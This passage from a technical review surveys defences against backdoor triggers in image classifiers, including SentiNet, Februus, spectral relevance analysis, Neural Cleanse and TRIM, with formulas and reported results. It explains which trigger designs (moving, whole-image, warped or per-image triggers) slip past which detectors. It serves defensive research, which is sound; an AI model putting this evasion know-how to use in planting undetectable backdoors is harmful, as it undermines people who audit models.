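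For a poisoned image $x$, they then subtract this estimate from the activations, usually at full strength, and let the rest of the network continue from $h_\ell(x)-\hat{b}_\ell$. AntidoteRT uses its difference only to choose pixels, whereas FIRE uses the whole difference, including its direction and size, and doesn't need to outline the trigger. Ahlers and colleagues list dependence on the trigger's spatial structure as a weakness of several earlier defences that locate a mask, including Usman and colleagues' 2022 work.

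Activations also avoid part of the class problem, because they don't depend on which class the defender asks about. But if the groups contain different objects, the average difference will include the difference between those objects.

Ahlers and colleagues can also remove this difference if they have a clean and a poisoned version of each image. Subtracting within each pair cancels the object's contribution to the extent that the trigger's effect simply adds to it. When they have no pairs, they blur, compress or otherwise degrade a poisoned image and compare it with the original. They expect degrading the image to weaken the trigger's features more than the object's. They average these differences as well, and can combine the result with the difference between the groups.

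Ahlers and colleagues tested the paired version with 100 image pairs for each of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. In more than half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network, correcting the activations at the best of five layers brought accuracy on poisoned images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy. In the worst case, an attack with a different trigger for each image, accuracy on poisoned images reached 84.1%, against 97.51% on clean images. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, and an unsuitable layer gave poor repairs for some attacks. These results are at the upper end of what a defender might achieve, because the researchers made the pairs by inserting known triggers and compared the layers by accuracy on poisoned images with known labels.

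## Triggers that move, spread or change between images

### The fixed-position condition

Averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel works only if the trigger sits in the same place in every image. Suppose the trigger adds heat $h$ to every pixel it covers, and let $c(p)$ be the share of poisoned images in which it covers pixel $p$. The trigger then contributes

$$c(p)\,h$$

to the average heatmap at $p$. For a white square that is always at the bottom right, $c(p)$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside it, so averaging preserves all of the trigger's heat.

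If an attacker instead places a 4 × 4 patch uniformly at random in a 32 × 32 image, its top left corner can be in any of 29 rows and 29 columns, which makes 841 positions. A pixel away from the border lies under the patch in 16 of them, so $c(p)$ is 16/841, or about 2%, and the average heatmap keeps only that fraction of the trigger's heat there. Averaging more images would reduce the noise, but the trigger's heat would still be faint and even across most of the image, with no peak to mark the trigger.

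Heatmaps are coarser than the image, which helps slightly. If each grid cell corresponds to 4 × 4 pixels, the patch overlaps a given non-border cell in 49 of its 841 possible positions, or about 6%. But AntidoteRT's fixed masks would still usually miss the patch. Even a 10 × 10 mask, which hides almost a tenth of the image, contains the whole patch in only 49 positions.

Small shifts matter less. If the patch moves by at most one pixel in each direction, it always covers the four pixels at the center of its usual position, and the average still peaks there.

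Some triggers stop working when they move. The one that Li and colleagues used usually failed after a shift of two or three pixels. But Lin and colleagues and Casper and colleagues both trained models that responded to patches at random positions, so an attacker can make a trigger that moves between images.

### Triggers without a place

A trigger that covers the whole image causes the opposite problem, because $c(p)$ is 1 everywhere. Suppose a faint pattern, blended over the entire image, adds the same heat $u$ to each of $n$ pixels. If the clean average is $a(p)$ and its mean over the image is $m$, normalising and subtracting gives

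$$D(p) = \frac{a(p)+u}{n(m+u)} - \frac{a(p)}{nm} = \frac{u\,(m-a(p))}{nm(m+u)}.$$

This is positive wherever the clean images have less heat than average. The difference heatmap therefore highlights the regions that matter least in clean images, whatever the trigger looks like. The clean average from the earlier four-cell example shows the effect with $u = 0.5$:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
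|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Poisoned average | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Difference after normalising | −0.025 | −0.025 | 0 | +0.05 |

Cell 4 comes out on top, as it did when it contained the trigger, although the trigger now affects all four cells equally.

When a trigger spreads across the whole image, identifying its pixels may not be useful, because a defender can't mask them all and still classify the image. Masking had little effect on DFST's style changes for this reason. Abbasi and colleagues also describe WaNet, which warps the image so slightly that people and many automated detectors miss it. A warp adds no separate pattern to find. For these triggers, it would be more useful to know which change to the whole image, such as blurring or recolouring it, stops the backdoor.

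### Pasting a region into other images

A compact trigger that moves is easier to deal with, because a defender can cut it out and test it on other images. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses the heatmap of one suspicious image to find a region, then pastes that region into clean images and counts how often the prediction changes. It combines the model's responses across images instead of its heatmaps, so the trigger can be in a different place in each poisoned image.

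For each image, their system works as follows:

1. Get the model's predicted class. Then divide the image into segments, run the model on each one, and note the two other classes that it predicts most confidently.
2. Draw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of the three classes, and keep the positions above 15% of the maximum.
3. Subtract each of the other two regions from the predicted class's region. This gives two narrower candidates alongside the original region.
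4. Paste each candidate into a set of clean images, 100 in most of the tests, and count how many the model now assigns to the predicted class.
5. Paste noise in the same shape into the same images, and record the model's average confidence.
6. Compare both numbers with those for clean images, and flag the image if they are unusually high.

The subtraction in step 3 reduces heat on parts of the image outside the trigger. In one example, the heatmap for a face with a trigger patch covered both the patch and the face, and subtracting the other classes' regions left mainly the patch.

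Step 5 controls for size. A large piece of an ordinary photograph can change predictions just by hiding the object, but noise of the same shape would also hide it and lower the model's confidence. Noise in place of a small trigger has little effect, even though the trigger itself changes the prediction. Chou and colleagues set the limit in step 6 by fitting a curve along the upper edge of the scores for clean images, so they need no examples of attacks.

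The tests covered two backdoored models and one ordinary model. The test on the ordinary model used an adversarial patch, a pattern optimised to fool a model without tampering with it.

| Model | Patch | Successful attacks | Detected | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser | Square at the bottom right | 368 | 365 | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector | Yellow flower on stop signs | 134 | 114 | 13.1% |
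| ImageNet classifier | Adversarial patch, random position | 338 | 333 | 4.8% |

The last row is good evidence that this approach can handle a moving patch. However, the patch covered about a quarter of the image, so even a coarse heatmap would almost certainly locate it. A 4 × 4 patch would be a harder test. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result for road signs to a coarser heatmap, which had 12 × 12 cells instead of 16 × 16.

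The method assumes that the heatmap includes the trigger. On the ResNets that Subramanya and colleagues attacked, Grad-CAM's peak was usually on the object, so a defender might have pasted pieces of an object such as a mountain bike into the clean images and learned nothing about the trigger. The trigger must also be compact and work on most images. A backdoor that affects only a few classes could look harmless when the clean images come from other classes.

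### Removing a region and repainting it

Flagging an image is of limited use to a self-driving car, which still has to recognise the sign. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, describe a system that tries to restore the image. It treats every incoming image the same way, without first deciding whether it is poisoned:

1. Draw a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class.
2. Replace the hottest region with a neutral colour.
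3. Fill the gap with plausible content.
4. Run the model on the repainted image, and use that prediction.

The system draws a new heatmap for each image, so the trigger doesn't have to stay in one place. Step 3 repaints the removed region using a generative adversarial network, in which one network fills gaps while others learn to distinguish its output from real images. Doan and colleagues train it on unlabelled clean images with grey boxes of random size and position. Removing the region without repainting it can reduce the model's performance by up to 10%. They use labelled clean images to choose the largest region they can remove while keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%.

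In backdoored models for four datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0.25% or less. On GTSRB, the model correctly classified 96.64% of the poisoned images and 95.13% of the clean ones after repainting. The clean images probably did slightly worse because their hottest region is part of the sign, whereas on a poisoned image it is mostly the trigger.

Februus did at least as well as AntidoteRT on poisoned GTSRB images, although the two were tested on different models and triggers. Februus used one heatmap at a time and no images known to be poisoned, which weakens the argument that a defender must average heatmaps to remove a trigger.

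Doan and colleagues used a stronger attack than Subramanya and colleagues did. Doan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and gave them the target label, so the models had many examples from which to learn the trigger itself. This probably made the trigger easier to find with Grad-CAM.

They also say that Grad-CAM is insensitive to the trigger's location, but they show only example images for triggers that move at test time. Lin and colleagues, however, found that Grad-CAM was much worse at finding their largest trigger on ResNet-50 when its position was random.

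The larger the trigger, the more of the image Februus has to repaint. When a trigger covered a quarter of each GTSRB image, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after repainting, but accuracy fell to 80.61%. If a trigger covered the whole image, Februus would have to repaint all of it, leaving nothing of the original to classify. Februus was also less effective on a face recogniser whose trigger was meant to work on only 50 of the 170 people, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 15.24%.

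### Sorting heatmaps into groups

If a trigger appears in only a few places, a defender can sort the heatmaps into groups before averaging them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) developed a sorting method called spectral relevance analysis and used it to find shortcuts that models had learned by accident, such as recognising horses by a photographer's tag. They did not test it on planted backdoors.

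The first step is to draw a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the pixels. Grad-CAM++ heatmaps could be used instead, since the grouping step needs only grids of numbers. That step compares every pair of heatmaps and looks for groups whose members are similar to each other but different from those in other groups.

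Spectral clustering finds the groups from eigenvalues. Let $W$ be the table of similarities between heatmaps, and let $K$ be a diagonal matrix containing the sum of each row of $W$. In the simplest version, the defender computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = K - W.$$

Suppose there are four heatmaps in two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. Two are close to zero, and the large gap after them indicates two groups. If the similarity between pairs were 0, both small eigenvalues would be exactly zero.

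In the final step, a person looks at each group and decides whether it shows a legitimate way to recognise the class. In the original method, this person also works out the number of groups from the eigenvalues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a two-dimensional plot, made from the eigenvectors, that shows each heatmap as a point and makes groups easier to spot.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the method to an older type of image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007. The heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. When the researchers added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The method also showed that a neural network relied on the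 padding around aeroplane photographs. People had missed this when they inspected heatmaps one by one.

The tag needed two groups because it was in different places on portrait and landscape photographs. Averaging within each group would likewise preserve the heat of a trigger with two positions. But the need for two groups also shows that the method compares heatmaps position by position. If a 4 × 4 patch moves at random in a 32 × 32 image, the patches in two images overlap by even one pixel only about 5% of the time. Two heatmaps could therefore mark the trigger perfectly without overlapping, and there would be no group to find.

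A defender doesn't need to know which images are poisoned, but there must be enough poisoned images to form a group. The defender also has to interpret the groups, because ordinary differences between scenes produce groups too, as the hurdles did.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still presents the method as a way to overcome the limits of individual heatmaps. In its example, half of the images of the digit 0 are red and all other digits are white. The heatmaps for 0 form two groups, one for colour and one for shape, even though both appear in the same strokes. So the method can sometimes separate types of evidence that share a location, though this is an easy test, with simple digits and two clear-cut strategies.

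An attacker who controls the training may be able to make heatmaps uninformative, which would undermine all of these methods.

### Searching for one patch that works on many images

*Neural Cleanse* doesn't use heatmaps. It needs the model and a set of correctly labelled clean images, and it searches for a small patch that would make the model assign all of them to the same class. For a suspected target class $t$, it looks for the mask $M$ and pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

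$$\sum_x \ell\big(t,\,f((1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\sum_p M(p).$$

Attackers use the same stamping formula. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ outputs class $t$ for the stamped image, and the second sum keeps the patch small. The system adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images.

It repeats this search for every class. Even a clean model has some patch that produces each class, but it is usually large. A backdoor offers a shortcut, so the patch for the target class should be unusually small. To decide what counts as unusual, the system takes the size $s_t$ of each class's patch, which is the sum of its mask values, and computes an anomaly index:

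$$\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{median}\big(|s-\text{median}(s)|\big)}.$$

For example, suppose the patches for five classes have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75 and 80. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 5 and 10, with a median of 10. The first class has an index of 58/14.8, or 3.9, and the second has an index of 0.7. The system flags classes whose patches are smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

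*Neural Cleanse* reports an index above 3 for all six backdoored models in its main test and below 2 for their clean counterparts. In four of the backdoored models, the attacker had used poisoned training data to plant a white square as the trigger, and the search found a similar patch in the right place. For GTSRB, the recovered patch had a size of 14.71, compared with 16 for the real trigger. The other two models were face recognisers with triggers designed to activate particular neurons. For these, the search found patches that were much smaller than the real triggers and in different places. These patches worked, so they revealed the backdoor, but they would have misled anyone trying to identify the real trigger.

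In principle, a moving trigger shouldn't be a problem, because if the model responds to the patch anywhere, the search can succeed by stamping it at any one position. But Doan and colleagues cite a study that found the method sensitive to the trigger's location, so this may not hold in practice.

Large triggers can escape detection because the method looks for unusually small ones. On GTSRB, it failed once the white square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. A blend over the whole image can still be small enough to detect, because the method measures size by adding up opacity across all pixels. On a 32 × 32 image, a blend with 10% opacity counts about the same as an opaque 10 × 10 patch. A warp is harder to detect because no fixed mask and pattern can describe it.

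When the attacker planted nine white squares in nine positions, one run found only one of them. Finding one trigger therefore does not show that the backdoor is gone. Three rounds of finding a patch and retraining the model to ignore it reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Neural Cleanse is still a standard point of comparison. In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside two newer detectors. The detectors caught models with successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that reconstruct a trigger work well against reusable patches but struggle when the trigger depends on the image.

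It is less clear how well SentiNet and Februus work, because Abad and colleagues tested neither. Their review of 183 papers on defences gives a general reason for caution about older results. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about a fifth of the papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. In Abad and colleagues' experiments, methods that worked on MNIST often failed on ImageNet.

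### Triggers that differ in every image

An input-aware attack uses a generator to make a different trigger for each image. This defeats most ways of comparing evidence across images, since the trigger from one image may not work in another. A defender can still test the regions of each image separately, as the TRIM system in *Beyond Small Patches* does.

Once it has filled in each candidate region in turn and checked the prediction, TRIM returns to the original image and repaints all the suspicious regions together. It can examine a new region even if nothing in its memory of earlier ones matches. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded before and after this treatment:

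| Trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 97.17% | 3.30% |
| Dynamic trigger | 93.53% | 3.56% |
| Two separate triggers | 91.56% | 3.45% |
| Trigger in several scattered parts | 88.21% | 2.03% |
| Input-aware trigger | 98.12% | 16.34% |

TRIM handled dynamic triggers, which vary in appearance or location, almost as well as a fixed patch. Input-aware triggers were harder to isolate, and TRIM's memory of earlier triggers was less useful because the new ones looked different. The result for dynamic triggers on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, is weak evidence of how well TRIM works, because the attack succeeded on only 10.46% of those images before any treatment and there was hardly a working backdoor to remove.

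Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on clean images fell from 91.89% to 85.83%, so some repainting damaged ordinary content. Repainting a region with the image generator Stable Diffusion is also slow, taking about 5.9 seconds, but a simpler algorithm takes 0.02 seconds and is enough for small images.

The two-trigger result depends on how the triggers interact. If either trigger alone is enough to produce the target class, filling in just one won't change the prediction, and TRIM could miss both. The paper acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a dominant trigger hides a weaker one.

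*Beyond Small Patches* also reports low attack success rates for blended triggers, but this is weak evidence about triggers that cover the whole image. The table of results lists the triggers as 3 × 3 pixels, and TRIM ignores any region larger than a quarter of the image, so it would skip a whole-image pattern even if the segmentation model could isolate it. ZIP, a competing defence that transforms the image without looking for a trigger region, did better than TRIM against blended triggers on CIFAR-10, with an attack success rate of 3.62% compared with 6.13%. On ImageNet-10, however, the same kind of attack still succeeded 88.12% of the time after ZIP, so removing the need to locate the trigger doesn't by itself solve the problem.

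Backdoor Trigger Segmentation, a recent method by Xue and colleagues cited in *Beyond Small Patches*, aims to outline varied triggers more precisely. *Beyond Small Patches* criticises earlier defences because they usually locate a trigger or transform the image without also checking which regions change the prediction. An accurate outline would make repainting less destructive, but a defender would still need to check whether the outlined region sets off the backdoor.
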